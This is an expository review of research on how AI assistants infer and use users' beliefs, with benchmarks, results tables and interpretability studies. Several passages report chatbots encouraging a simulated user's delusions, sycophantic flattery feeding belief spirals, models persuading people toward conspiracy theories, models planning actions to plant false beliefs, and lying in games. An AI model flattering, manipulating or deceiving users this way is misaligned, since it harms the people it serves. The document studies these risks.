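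Researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London tested several chatbots with the same invented user, who showed symptoms of psychosis. Grok and Gemini encouraged the delusions and isolated the user, while Claude and a newer ChatGPT model didn't, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety*. So how a chatbot responds to such a user depends at least partly on its developer's choices.

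The Decoder, a technology news site, describes simulations by Chandra and colleagues in which users fell into delusional spirals more often the more a chatbot flattered them. Limiting the chatbot to true information reduced the risk, as did making users aware that chatbots can flatter, but neither removed it. A chatbot limited to true information can still choose the facts that support what the user already thinks. For example, an assistant could truthfully tell Maya that some employers require three months' notice and never suggest that she check her own contract. Because the users were simulated, the results show how a spiral could develop but don't measure how often real users fall into one.

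### Was it evidence or influence?

A user who changes her mind after talking to an assistant may have learned something, or the assistant may have worn her down. *BeliefShift* (Myakala, Agrawal and Manche, 2026), a benchmark, tries to distinguish revision, a change caused by new evidence, from drift, a change caused by the model's nudging without new evidence. A related concern is over-alignment, in which a model mirrors the user's views more and more closely as the conversations go on.

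The benchmark consists of 2,400 scripted histories of 10 to 50 sessions each, about health, politics, personal values and products. In each session, the user's belief stays the same, changes because of new evidence, contradicts something said earlier, or comes under pressure without new evidence. People scored the user's beliefs after every session on scales from −1 to 1. The models then read the session and predicted those scores, in one setting with up to five earlier sessions that a search had retrieved. Myakala and colleagues calculated four measures:

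- Revision accuracy compares a model's error with the size of the real change. If a user's trust in a treatment falls from 0.6 to 0.2 and the model estimates 0.3, the error is a quarter of the change and the score is 0.75.
- The drift score is meant to be high when a model's estimate stays put in sessions with pressure but no evidence.
- Contradiction resolution is the average credit, as judged by people, for acknowledging that the user has contradicted an earlier statement and trying to reconcile the two.
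- Evidence sensitivity is how often the estimate moves noticeably in sessions with evidence, minus how often it does so in sessions with only pressure.

These are the results with retrieved sessions:

| Model | Revision accuracy | Drift score | Contradiction resolution | Evidence sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.42 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
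| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| LLaMA-3 70B | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.39 |
| Mistral-Large | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.31 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.24 |
| LLaMA-3 8B | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.19 |

Myakala and colleagues conclude that, across all the models, those that follow real changes well are bad at resisting drift, but the table shows this trade-off only among the top three. Apart from GPT-4o, models with higher revision accuracy are mostly better at resisting drift too, and the correlation between the two scores across all seven models is about +0.5.

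The drift score is also hard to interpret. As printed, its formula multiplies the change in the model's estimate by the change in the user's actual belief. If the user's belief doesn't move, the product is zero and the model gets a perfect 1, however much its estimate moved. A model can lose points only when the user's belief moves a little and the model's estimate moves in the same direction, which is what a good user model should do. GPT-4o's low drift score might therefore reflect the same skill as its high revision accuracy.

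Evidence sensitivity doesn't have this problem. On that measure, every model changed its estimate more readily for evidence than for pressure, though the difference was slight for the smallest model. But the users' beliefs were scripted, so no model could influence them. The results show how steadily models from 2024 estimate a user's beliefs. They aren't evidence that assistants change people's opinions, although Myakala and colleagues say their results show the mirroring effect already happening in production models.

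Experiments with real people show that AI assistants can influence beliefs. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) found that GPT-4o was as effective at strengthening people's belief in conspiracy theories as at weakening it, according to a page about the psychologist Gordon Pennycook by the research organisation FAR.AI. Changing people's minds was the aim in those experiments, whereas drift in beliefs would be a side effect of ordinary help.

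### Inducing beliefs through action

An assistant that can act on a user's behalf can change what people believe by affecting what they see, without arguing. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models plan such actions. A model had to give characters certain beliefs by moving objects and sending people in and out of rooms. For example, to make Olivia wrongly believe the coffee machine is in the kitchen, it could let her see the machine there, send her out and then move it. Harder tasks combined up to three goals or required a belief about another character's belief.

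Six models attempted 600 tasks, and 40 people attempted 15 each. On the 440 tasks that involved a false belief, GPT-5 succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 48% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 36% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 34% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two older Claude models almost never succeeded. GPT-5 was the only model that did better than the human group, whose results did not differ significantly from Sonnet 4.5's.

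The human group were online participants who had passed two simple versions of the task, so they aren't a sample of people in general. They dragged items around a screen, while the models issued commands. The models' success also varied more than people's between settings such as a hospital and a wedding. The characters went wherever the model sent them and never became suspicious, which makes them much easier to deceive than Tom.

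All the models, like the people, did better when the target beliefs were true. Slater and colleagues call this a positive signal for alignment, but it is a weak one. Producing a true belief only requires showing someone the facts, while producing a false one also requires hiding some of them, so the difference may be unrelated to a model's willingness to deceive. The gap was also much smaller for GPT-5 than for the other capable models, so it may not last as models improve.

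### Does a better user model make manipulation easier?

Everything that would help an assistant correct Maya's mistake would also help it exploit that mistake. If it knows that she fears Tom's suspicion, it can write a more careful letter, or it can talk her into paying for legal advice she doesn't need. It could do the second because its developer profits, because someone else instructed it to, or because it picked up a goal of its own in training. Since it chooses which clauses to quote and which drafts to offer, it could mislead her without saying anything false.

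Current evidence suggests that this isn't the main way chatbots persuade people. *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters* (Petrova, 2025) describes two large studies, published in Science and Nature, in which chatbots changed people's political views by overwhelming them with factual claims, some of them made up, rather than by tailoring arguments to each person's personality. If so, an assistant can persuade a user even if it models her poorly. But knowing someone's personality is less useful to a manipulator than knowing what she is wrong about, what she is afraid of and which documents she hasn't read. An assistant with months of saved notes may know all of this about Maya, and the studies don't rule out that such knowledge would make it more persuasive.

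A model's willingness to persuade or deceive also matters, and it varies between models of similar ability. The page on *Gordon Pennycook* also summarizes a February 2026 test of whether models would try to persuade people on extreme topics such as radicalization. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models almost never complied, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request. In Ackerman's game, models with a reasoning trace sometimes lied to their opponents, which the rules allowed, but the newest versions from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lied less than earlier ones. Developers can apparently make a model less inclined to deceive without making it worse at understanding people.

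The strongest reply to the concern is that poor user models also do harm, even when nobody intends it. An assistant that misses Maya's false belief may lead her to resign two months early. An assistant that can't tell a novelist's plot from a sincere delusion will either encourage deluded users or lecture novelists. An assistant can also be sycophantic with almost no user model, by agreeing with whatever the user has just said.

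There is a good case for better user models, but not for trusting whatever an assistant does with them. One reasonable test is whether Maya would object if she knew what the assistant had done and why. She wouldn't mind if it quoted the notice clause because it thought she had the rule wrong, but she would object if it left the clause out because a later leaving date would keep her subscribed longer. An outsider would find the second case hard to detect from the transcript, because the letter would look the same as one from an assistant that had missed her mistake.

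## Why a correct inference often fails to change the reply

If someone asks an assistant what notice period Maya has in mind, it may correctly answer "three months" and then write her a letter with a leaving date three months away. This would look careless in a human helper, because we expect people to use what they have just worked out. Language models often don't, and several studies have tried to measure how often and explain why.

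### Literal and functional theory of mind

Riemer and colleagues distinguish literal theory of mind, which is answering questions about a mental state correctly, from functional theory of mind, which is acting well using that understanding. They drew the distinction after having models play 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against an opponent that always made the same move. The models soon predicted that an opponent that had always played rock would play it again, but they still chose all three moves about equally often, even though paper would have won every time.

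To measure literal theory of mind, Riemer and colleagues compare a model's predictions with what the other player does. For functional theory of mind they use regret, the reward a model loses by not playing as well as possible against this particular opponent:

regret = (r₁* − r₁) + (r₂* − r₂) + … + (r_T* − r_T)

Here r_t is the model's reward in round t, r_t* is the reward from the best possible play, and T is the number of rounds. A win is worth 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1, so a model that chooses at random has an average regret of 1 point per round.

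Mixtral, an open model from 2023, predicted its opponent's move 96.7% of the time. Its regret was 0.54 points per round, but would have been 0.05 if it had played the winning reply to its own predictions. The basic version of Llama 2 70B predicted equally well but played almost as badly as random play, with a regret of 0.97.

Giving the model the right prediction didn't fully solve the problem. When the prompt included the opponent's next move, Llama 3 70B still had a regret of 0.24, or 0.15 if the prompt also stressed maximizing reward. A simple program that learned from the results of earlier rounds had a regret of 0.08 without any such help. A small DeepSeek reasoning model showed the opposite pattern, with a regret of only 0.07 even though it predicted its opponent's move correctly just 64% of the time.

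These models are old, and a repeated game is very different from a resignation letter, so the definition applies here better than the numbers do. A literal test checks whether the model can say what Maya believes about her notice period. A functional test measures how much worse off the reply leaves her than the best reply would have, which is harder to score because conversations have no table of payoffs.

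### The mouldy crisps

*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) looked for the same gap in everyday situations, using 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, a can of Pringles has mouldy crisps in it, and Mary picks up the can in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. Each story had three questions, in this case whether Mary is aware of the mould, whether she will pay for the crisps or report the mould, and, if she paid, whether that was reasonable.

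| Model | Awareness | What she will do | Whether it was reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

Guessing would score 50% on each question. GPT-4o nearly always answered that Mary didn't know about the mould, yet it usually judged her unreasonable for buying the crisps.

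The awareness scores probably overstate the models' ability. The main character is unaware in every story, so a model that always answered "no" would get 100%. This might explain why Llama 3.2 1B scored 91.8% while the larger 3B version scored 62.1%. The last question is also slightly ambiguous, since a model could take it to ask whether buying mouldy crisps is a good idea. But people answered the three questions more consistently than the models did, so the wording can't be the whole explanation.

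When the prompt included the awareness question and the model's own answer to it, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 67.0% to 96.9% on what the character would do, and from 24.9% to 84.1% on whether that behavior was reasonable. This reminder contained nothing the model hadn't already worked out. Claude could evidently use the fact that Mary was unaware, but usually didn't apply it to the other questions by itself. The reminder helped GPT-4o less, raising its score on reasonableness to only 42.2%.

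A general instruction to think step by step helped Claude much less, raising the two scores to 77.2% and 39.4%. GPT-4o's reasoning about another story suggests why. Emily has a venomous snake hidden in her toolbox, and a neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox. GPT-4o reasoned at length about what the neighbour would do "upon knowing or suspecting" that there was a snake inside, but not about whether the neighbour could know this, and concluded that the neighbour would call animal control.

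To answer these questions, a model still has to predict and judge other people's behavior. Predicting Mary's next move even counts as literal theory of mind under Riemer and colleagues' definition. Neither study tests whether a model helps someone who has a false belief.

### When the user asks for the wrong thing

Ruan and colleagues built BASIS to test this. In their main example, a user's program stops with an error because Python can't find a module. The user concludes that the package is missing and asks an agent to reinstall it. The package is already installed, but the program is running in a different Python environment, a separate installation with its own set of packages. An agent that follows this request will reinstall the package successfully, but the error will come back.

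To find out how common this is, the researchers had people with software engineering expertise read 100 real conversations between programmers and coding agents. The user's instruction was complete and correct in 53 of them. In the other 47 it left out something necessary (24 cases), contained something wrong (14) or both (9), and following it to the letter would not have finished the job in any of the 47. The agents responded as follows:

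| What the agent did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Followed the instruction literally | 22 |
| Asked a question but stayed within the user's mistaken view of the problem | 16 |
| Noticed the gap and acted on it | 9 (19.1%) |

With so few cases, the true rate for noticing and acting could be anywhere from about 10% to 33%. The 47% also covers more than false beliefs, since people often leave things out of instructions and expect the other person to fill them in. Only 23 of the instructions contained an actual error. The researchers chose conversations of more than eight turns, which may be more likely to have started badly. They also didn't ask the agents what they thought the users believed, so some of the 38 that didn't fix the problem may never have inferred the belief.

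The benchmark makes it possible to compare how well a model infers a user's beliefs with how well it helps the user. It has 390 cases: 120 about personal preferences, 100 about software, 100 about teaching and 70 about culture. The figures here come from the October 2026 version, which replaced a February version called SynchToM. A language model wrote the cases from existing datasets, giving each user a profile, a false belief and a short request based on that belief. In one case, a home cook wants to dissolve sesame paste in boiling water to make hot pot stock, because miso and curry paste work that way. InternLM suggested adding egg yolk or cornstarch to make the paste mix. GPT-5 explained that the paste is for a dipping sauce.

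Ruan and colleagues compared two ways of asking for help. In the separate condition, a model received the user's request and a brief description of what the user had seen, and simply had to help. It inferred the user's belief and profile in separate calls, whose answers it didn't see when writing the solution. In the guided condition, one prompt told it to infer the belief and profile and then use them in its solution. Another language model marked each solution against a checklist of yes-or-no points. These are the average scores for solutions across the four domains, out of 100:

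| Model | Separate | Guided | Guided, with 10 turns of history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 42.3 | 47.5 | 61.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32.6 | 37.9 | 69.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.4 | 37.5 | 68.4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 19.6 | 31.2 | 62.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 13.8 | 15.7 | 42.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 5.5 | 11.2 | 28.5 |

Guidance helped GPT-5.6 Sol most (13.0 points), followed by Qwen3.8-27B (11.6 points). The other four gained between 2 and 6 points on average, and Claude Sonnet 5 did worse with guidance on the cases about preferences.

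The low scores in the separate condition don't mean that models ignored the user three times out of four. The researchers deliberately made what the user had seen fit both the user's theory and the real cause. A sensible assistant might therefore ask a question or suggest a quick check, which would earn little credit on a checklist based on the real cause. Some of GPT-5.6 Sol's poor solutions also probably came from failing to infer the user's belief, since it averaged 45.6 on the checklist for beliefs even when it only had to say what the user believed.

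Ten turns of history helped much more than guidance did, but the two are hard to compare because the history reveals a lot about the problem as well as the user. It shows the user trying things that fail because of the real cause. The researchers also tested history only in the guided condition, so these results don't show whether telling a model to consider the user's beliefs still helps mid-conversation, which is where Maya's assistant would need it.

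### Modelling the user or thinking longer?

A model that infers a belief and a profile before it answers also writes more first, and extra reasoning often helps by itself. Ruan and colleagues therefore tested an ordinary instruction to think step by step. It raised GPT-5.6 Sol's average only from 24.4 to 26.0 and Qwen3.8-27B's from 19.6 to 20.7, far below the 37.5 and 31.2 they reached with guidance. A difference of more than 10 points is hard to attribute to length, although the two prompts may not produce equally long answers and a strong model may reason carefully without being told to.

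The researchers also varied the information models received about the user, giving them the correct belief, the correct profile, both, or a belief and profile from a different case. Correct information generally improved the solutions, while mismatched information lowered the average for every model. This suggests that the gains did not come only from having more text to work with.

So the gain seems to depend on the content of a model's reasoning more than its length. It is less clear that the reasoning has to be about the user. Every case in BASIS contains a mistake, and correctly identifying the user's belief means describing that mistake. A model that is given this description, or has to write it, has a strong hint about where to look. The instructions for writing the checklists also required an explicit rejection of the misconception, which a model is more likely to provide if it has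 just described the misconception.

A useful control would be the prompt "Check whether this request rests on a mistaken assumption," which doesn't mention the user's beliefs or background. If it worked as well as guidance, the benefit would come from checking the premise. That might be enough for the Python error, but not for Maya, who may know the rule and be offering extra notice.

BASIS also includes no users whose beliefs are true, so it can't test whether guidance makes a model wrongly attribute false beliefs to people, an error o1-preview often made in stories about true beliefs.

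Ruan and colleagues also tried the idea on groups of AI agents that each held part of the information. Telling agents to consider what the others knew and believed raised Qwen3.8-27B's score from 67.4 to 75.3 on one test of group decisions. But in the same instruction, the agents were also told to share evidence that others might lack and to ask targeted questions, which is good advice for any group, so this result doesn't show that considering others' beliefs caused the gain either.

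Training produced a similar improvement. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to write down the user's belief and profile before its solution, with rewards for all three. With ten turns of history, its average solution score rose from 31.6 to 41.1. Without history, the gain was only 4 points. The largest share of the reward was for the solution, so the model might have improved nearly as much with no reward for inferring beliefs. Training a second copy on solutions alone would test this.

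One example from this experiment clearly shows the difference between inferring a user's belief and using that inference. A developer's website could connect to its database, but a command-line tool that should have used the same settings could not, and reported a missing security certificate. The developer thought the tool was looking for the certificate in the wrong folder and asked for the file paths to be rewritten. Both the original model and the trained one described this belief correctly. The original then treated it as true and rewrote the paths, while the trained model worked out that the tool never received the certificate settings and passed them to it. The researchers picked this pair of answers for its clear contrast, so it doesn't show how often training has this effect.

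### From a mental state to what happens next

A poor solution in BASIS can come from a wrong inference or from failing to use a correct one. In *DialToM*, Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these two causes using real conversations from counselling, emotional support and charity fundraising. In one task, a model read part of a conversation and chose the option that best described a speaker's belief, desire, intention, emotion, knowledge or trust. In the other, it saw a correct description of all six but not the conversation, and chose which of four continuations fitted. Guessing would score 25% on both tasks.

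Most of the 14 models inferred mental states correctly at least 80% of the time but scored 25% or less on forecasting how the conversation would continue. GPT-5 scored 93–95% on inference, depending on the type of conversation, and 15–17% on forecasting. Gemini 3 Pro was the exception, scoring 98–99% on inference and 80–87% on forecasting.

GPT-4.1 picked the right continuation in only 6% of the counselling cases, well below chance, so something must have drawn it to the wrong ones. GPT-4o had written those to resemble the right one closely, and it may have made people say exactly what their profiles suggest, which real people seldom do. When the researchers used unrelated continuations as the wrong answers, GPT-5 scored 95% on counselling. This fits the view of Yadav and colleagues that models usually rely on topic and wording, but it also shows how much the result depends on the wrong options.

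A professional counsellor got all 20 questions in a small sample right. A second expert, one of the authors, got 80%, the same as Gemini 3 Pro. So the task is possible, at least for the questions the researchers kept. They had discarded nearly half of the forecasting questions because the people checking them didn't agree on the answer.

Weaker models did much better when given Gemini's written reasoning. Mistral 24B's score on counselling rose from 5.9% to 60.0% with Gemini's reasoning, but only to 7.0% with GPT-5's. The researchers removed mentions of the option letters, but the text still explained why the incorrect options were wrong, so Mistral may have just followed it to the answer.

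DialToM tests whether models can infer the consequences of a mental state without seeing the dialogue. In practice, an assistant can always read the conversation, and models did steadily better as the researchers restored the dialogue. The test isolates a weakness in this kind of inference, but it probably exaggerates how much that weakness affects users.

In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (October 2026), Saxena, Janzen and Maaß asked whether models that recognize a mental state can't use it to predict or judge behaviour, or can but don't. They call the recognition "explicit" theory of mind and the use "applied". On the SimpleToM stories, Llama 3.1 8B recognized what characters knew 99.4% of the time but predicted their behaviour correctly only 28.9% of the time. Its overall score of 51.5% doesn't show this gap.

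Reminding the model of the character's mental state raised its score on behaviour to 63.2%. Adding a small, temporary adjustment to its weights for each question raised this to 69.7%. A reminder shouldn't help much if the model lacks the ability, so much of the gap in this case seems to come from not using an ability it has.

Other results in the same study suggest the opposite. An answered example raised Llama's score on behaviour to 66.0% but lowered its score on whether the behaviour was reasonable from 26.2% to 14.0%. If the example had taught the model to apply mental states in general, both scores should have risen. The researchers also gave models a correct table of the mental states in DynToM, the test in which a character's mental states change from scene to scene. On questions about change, the best model, Qwen2.5-7B, still scored only 42.2% with the table, compared with 35.7% without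 it.

Saxena and colleagues tested only three models, with 7 to 20 billion parameters, and they leave open whether larger ones behave the same way. The size of the gap also depends on how researchers measure it. Gu and colleagues tested nominally the same Llama model on the same stories and reported 88.1% for awareness, 38.5% for behaviour and 54.6% for reasonableness. Both studies found a large gap, but their reasonableness scores differ by 28 points.

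The gap between inference and action is even wider when agents have to act together. *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents household tasks in a simulated home, where each agent could see only part of the situation and send few messages. On the hardest tasks, seven frontier models answered 45.0% of direct questions about beliefs correctly but scored 0.0% on completing the tasks reliably. The researchers traced 93% of the failures they examined to problems such as withholding information a partner needed. The zero partly reflects the difficulty of the tasks, because the benchmark generates harder ones as models improve. The models were also weak at inference, since they got more than half of the belief questions wrong.

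### Looking for the belief inside the model

When an assistant writes Maya the wrong letter, the reply alone doesn't show whether the assistant missed her belief or failed to use it. Researchers can look for the belief in the model's internal activity with a probe, a simple classifier trained on that activity.

As a model processes text, each of its layers represents each token as a long list of numbers. To build a probe, a researcher runs many conversations through the model, records the list at one layer and one token, and labels each conversation with what the user believed. The classifier then learns how much weight to give each number. In the simplest kind of probe,

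p = σ(w · x)

where x is the list of numbers, w holds the weights, w · x multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results, and σ squeezes the total into a range from 0 to 1. The output p is the probability that the user holds the belief. The researcher then tests the probe on new conversations. It should also beat a classifier that sees only the words, since the user's wording may give the belief away without any help from the model.

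In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) used probes to show people what a chatbot had inferred about them. Their system, TalkTuner, displayed the user's likely age, gender, education and social status beside the chat. These profile traits are easier to detect than a changing belief. The probes were right 94–98% of the time on artificial conversations with LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open model now very old.

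TalkTuner also let people change what the model had inferred about the user by adding a vector to the model's internal activations. When someone asked about getting to Hawaii, the chatbot first suggested direct and connecting flights. After the researchers set the user's inferred social status to low, it claimed there were no direct flights.

The probes that read the user model more accurately were less effective for changing it. The researchers trained one set of probes at the point where the model was about to complete the sentence "I think the age of this user is", and another at the end of the user's own message. The first set read all four attributes slightly more accurately. But changing the model's activity along the second set's directions altered its answers as intended for 93–100% of test questions, compared with 80–93% for the first set. This looks like a small example of the distinction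 between literal and functional theory of mind, since what a model can report about a user isn't quite the same as what shapes its reply.

### How a model looks back

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, went beyond probes and traced how a model gets from a story to a character's belief. In their stories, two people each fill a container that nobody can see into. Suppose Bob fills one with beer, then Carla fills another with coffee, and the question is what Carla believes is in hers. In Llama 3 70B, the answer emerges in four steps:

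1. The model marks each person, container and drink as first or second in the story.
2. At the word "coffee", it stores the marks for Carla and her container alongside the mark for the drink.
3. When the question names Carla and her container, their marks match the ones stored at "coffee", and the model retrieves the drink's mark, "second".
4. It uses "second" to find the word "coffee" and gives that as its answer.

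The researchers call each retrieval a lookback. The model leaves information where it first appeared, marked with a kind of address, and retrieves it when a question requires it. This makes sense for a system that processes text from start to finish, before the question appears.

Their best evidence comes from copying part of the model's activity from a second story into the original. The correct answer to the original story was "coffee". The second story reversed the order and used different drinks, and its answer was "tea". If the copied activity held the answer itself, the model should have output "tea". At the layers between steps 3 and 4, it output "beer", because the activity held only the mark "first" and the first drink in the original story was beer.

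When the story says that Carla can watch Bob, a further lookback retrieves what he did, which lets the model answer questions about what she knows about his container. Prakash and colleagues are less sure about the details of that step. They also examined only questions that the model had answered correctly, in very simple stories. Their work explains how a model can succeed with beliefs that follow directly from who did what, but it explains less about why a model fails with a belief like Maya's, which nobody states.

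### A user's belief, several turns later

*(How) do LLMs track user beliefs?* (Kamdar, 2025) is the study closest to Maya's situation. Kamdar had GPT-5-mini play users who believed, rejected or were unsure about one of 121 common claims, such as "the Great Wall is visible from space". The user revealed this view in the first message, talked about something else for three to six turns, and then returned to the claim with a neutral question. Kamdar put a probe on the last token of that question in Qwen3-8B, a small open model.

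In the longer conversations, which included the detour, the probe identified the user's belief 81.7% of the time on claims that weren't in its training data. A classifier that used only the words scored 57.9%, and guessing would be right about a third of the time. Without the detour, the probe scored 93.1% and the classifier 86.4%. The longer conversations are better evidence that the model itself had represented the belief, because the probe outperformed the classifier by more in them.

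Kamdar then blocked the model from looking back at the first message while it processed the final token. Accuracy fell to 38–40%, close to chance, even after Kamdar trained new probes under the same conditions. Accuracy stayed above 80% for a separate probe of whether the claim was true. The model apparently represented the user's belief separately from the facts and retrieved it from the earlier message when needed. This retrieval matches the lookbacks that Prakash and colleagues found.

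In the last experiment, Kamdar tried to make the model treat the user as holding a different belief by adding the matching direction to its activations, but the replies didn't change reliably. The direction for "the user believes this" differed a lot from one claim to another, so there may be no single direction that works for all claims. Kamdar also had trouble running a related test properly, and the study covers only one small model and artificial users.

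### What decoding a belief shows

A successful probe shows that a simple classifier can read the information from the model's activity at that point, but not that the model uses it. The numbers the classifier relies on may have no effect on the reply. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) reports that probes could recover an assistant's beliefs before and after new evidence, but couldn't show whether those beliefs influenced its predictions. The researchers therefore went on to change the beliefs directly.

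Changing the activity is a better test, but it can also mislead. A large enough change might alter the reply through a route the model never normally uses. A change that has no effect, like Kamdar's, may only mean that the researcher chose the wrong direction. The title *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) suggests another problem. If representations do change that much, a probe that reads Maya's belief correctly in week one might misread it in week three.

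Even so, there is growing evidence that models represent information they don't act on. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) tested six models and found that they represent what a speaker intends more reliably than they act on it. Guo and colleagues studied changed preferences and found that a classifier could usually detect the current preference inside a model that had just answered with the old one. Together with the effect of reminders, these findings make it likely that at least some bad replies occur because the model fails to use a belief it has already represented.

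For a case like Maya's, an experiment would have to combine these methods. Researchers could collect many requests that rest on an unstated false belief, probe the model for that belief just before it replies, and compare the cases in which it corrected the user with those in which it didn't. If the probe found the belief equally often in both groups, the model would be failing to use it, and a reminder might be enough to fix the reply. If the belief was mostly missing when the model didn't correct the user, a reminder wouldn't help, and the model would need to get better at inferring what users believe.

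## Ways to build a better model of the user

Developers can improve an assistant's user model by training it on simulated users whose thoughts they know, by having it keep a written record of the user state, or by teaching it to ask. These approaches change different things, and their costs fall on different people:

| Approach | What changes | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Training on simulated users | The model itself, for everyone who uses it | The developer, once for each model |
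| A written record | What the model reads about Maya before it replies | Maya, in privacy and in time spent correcting it |
| Asking | What Maya tells the assistant today | Maya, a little for each question |

### Training on simulated users

Real conversations show what users wrote but not what they thought, so a model that learns from them copies replies by assistants that were guessing too. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Mind2Dialogue*, avoid this problem by inventing the user. Their program starts with a persona and a scenario that gives this person a reason to seek help. It also keeps a written state, which contains running notes on the conversation (such as unresolved goals), slowly changing facts (such as values and constraints) and short-lived ones (such as mood and current worries). Each turn has three steps:

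1. The program writes a new state, using the persona, the previous state and the conversation so far.
2. A simulated user writes a message, using the persona, the new state and the conversation so far.
3. A teacher writes the assistant's reply, using the persona, the same new state and the conversation including the new message.

The next state depends partly on the teacher's reply, so good advice can change what the simulated user believes. Another model, the student, then trains on the messages from these conversations, without the states, and becomes more likely to write what the teacher wrote.

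If Maya were one of these users, her state might include her belief that her notice period is three months and her fear of Tom's suspicion. When she asks for a letter, the teacher uses this state and tells her about the one-month clause. The student has only her messages and the contract, so it has to learn which signs in them call for that correction. Unlike the model that Ruan and colleagues trained for BASIS, the student never has to write down the user's belief.

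GPT-4o-mini played both the user and the teacher, with 289 personas. The student trained on 8,244 examples, of which 3,312 were dialogues and the rest were questions and answers about the simulated users. Wang and colleagues trained three small open models this way. These are their scores before and after, in percent:

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing replies that follow the user's preferences (PrefEval) | 23.4 → 56.8 | 24.5 → 65.4 | 52.5 → 79.1 |
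| Choosing the reply that suits the user (PersonaMem-v2) | 32.0 → 42.0 | 23.9 → 37.5 | 30.1 → 40.3 |
| Beliefs of story characters (ToMi) | 80.5 → 82.3 | 63.6 → 70.6 | 78.1 → 80.3 |
| What a character believes (BigToM) | 31.0 → 44.0 | 18.5 → 43.3 | 30.2 → 22.0 |
| What a character will do (BigToM) | 23.5 → 31.0 | 39.5 → 57.3 | 59.2 → 52.2 |

The gains in following preferences are large, ranging from 26.6 points for OLMo to 40.9 for Llama. The theory-of-mind results are mixed, because OLMo got worse on both BigToM tasks. A model gets credit on BigToM only if it answers correctly both when the character has seen a change and when the character hasn't, so it can't do well by always expecting people to be wrong. Wang and colleagues don't know why OLMo declined. It had the highest starting score on actions, and so the most room to fall on that task, but on beliefs it started level with Qwen, which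 improved by 13 points.

A further experiment trained Llama on the dialogues and the questions separately. Training on dialogues alone raised its PrefEval score to 66.0% but left its PersonaMem-v2 score almost unchanged, at 24.8%. Training on questions alone did the reverse, with 22.7% on PrefEval and 38.6% on PersonaMem-v2. The two sets differ in size, so the comparison isn't exact, but the result looks a lot like the gap between literal and functional theory of mind, because practice at answering questions about users mainly improved the model's answers to such questions.

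### What an informed teacher can't teach

It isn't clear how much of the gain comes from the teacher's knowledge of the state, because the main experiments include no student that learned from a teacher without that knowledge. Such a student might have improved nearly as much just from training on thousands of conversations in which an assistant pays attention to the user. The method may also add little to stronger models, since GPT-5-mini scored 90.8% on PrefEval without this training, higher than any of the three students.

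Copying a teacher who knows more than the student has a more basic problem. Wang and colleagues show that the ideal student would give each reply as often as the teacher does, averaged over all the states that fit what the student can see. Suppose one in ten simulated users who write a certain message have their notice period wrong. The teacher warns only those users, so the ideal student would give the warning in one conversation out of ten, without knowing which users need it. A student that always picked its most likely reply would never give it. But in the earlier example, the warning became worth giving at a 2% chance of a mistake, so a 10% chance is enough to justify warning all of these users.

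The teacher also has little need to ask the user questions, because it already has information about what the user thinks. A student that copies it may learn to sound well informed when it should ask. This follows from the training objective, though nobody has measured how often it happens. Copying therefore probably works best when the conversation contains enough evidence to show what the user thinks.

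Generating conversations takes little work, since nobody has to label each one. People checked 1,240 of them and accepted 98% as coherent and consistent with the state. That is good evidence that the simulator produces conversations that match the state, but not that real users behave like the simulator.

### Keeping a written record

Training can't tell a model what Maya said last week. For that, it needs her earlier messages or a record of them. Besides the old values, dates and reasons that help an assistant avoid stale values, the record should show where each entry came from, and keep what Maya believes separate from what is true. Early in week three, before she has read the notice clause, a good record might look like this:

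| Entry | Now | Before | Source | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice period in her contract | One month | – | Clause she pasted, week one | Check that no later agreement changed it |
| Notice period she believes in | Three months | – | "Must give three months' notice", week one | Tell her about the clause |
| Where she wants to work | The north | Near her current home | Inferred from her move, week two | Check again if the move falls through |
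| Hours she wants | Unknown | Unknown | No evidence | Ask before searching for jobs |
| When she decided to leave | Unknown | – | She has never said | Put no date for it in the letter |
| Her father's health | Ill | – | She said so, week two | Leave out of messages to Tom |

When Maya reads the clause, only the second row changes. "One month" replaces "three months", which moves to the "Before" column. If the record had a single entry for "notice period", the assistant would have had to choose between her belief and the contract, and either choice would have lost something it needs. (HopTrace's records do a similar job for stories.)

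The hard part is keeping such a record up to date. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tested this with 892 real facts that changed over time. For example, a memory might contain both "Peter Sagan plays for Bora-Hansgrohe" and a later note that he plays for TotalEnergies. Both notes match the question "Which team does he play for now?" about equally well, so on questions like this, a search based on similar wording put an outdated note first 53% of the time.

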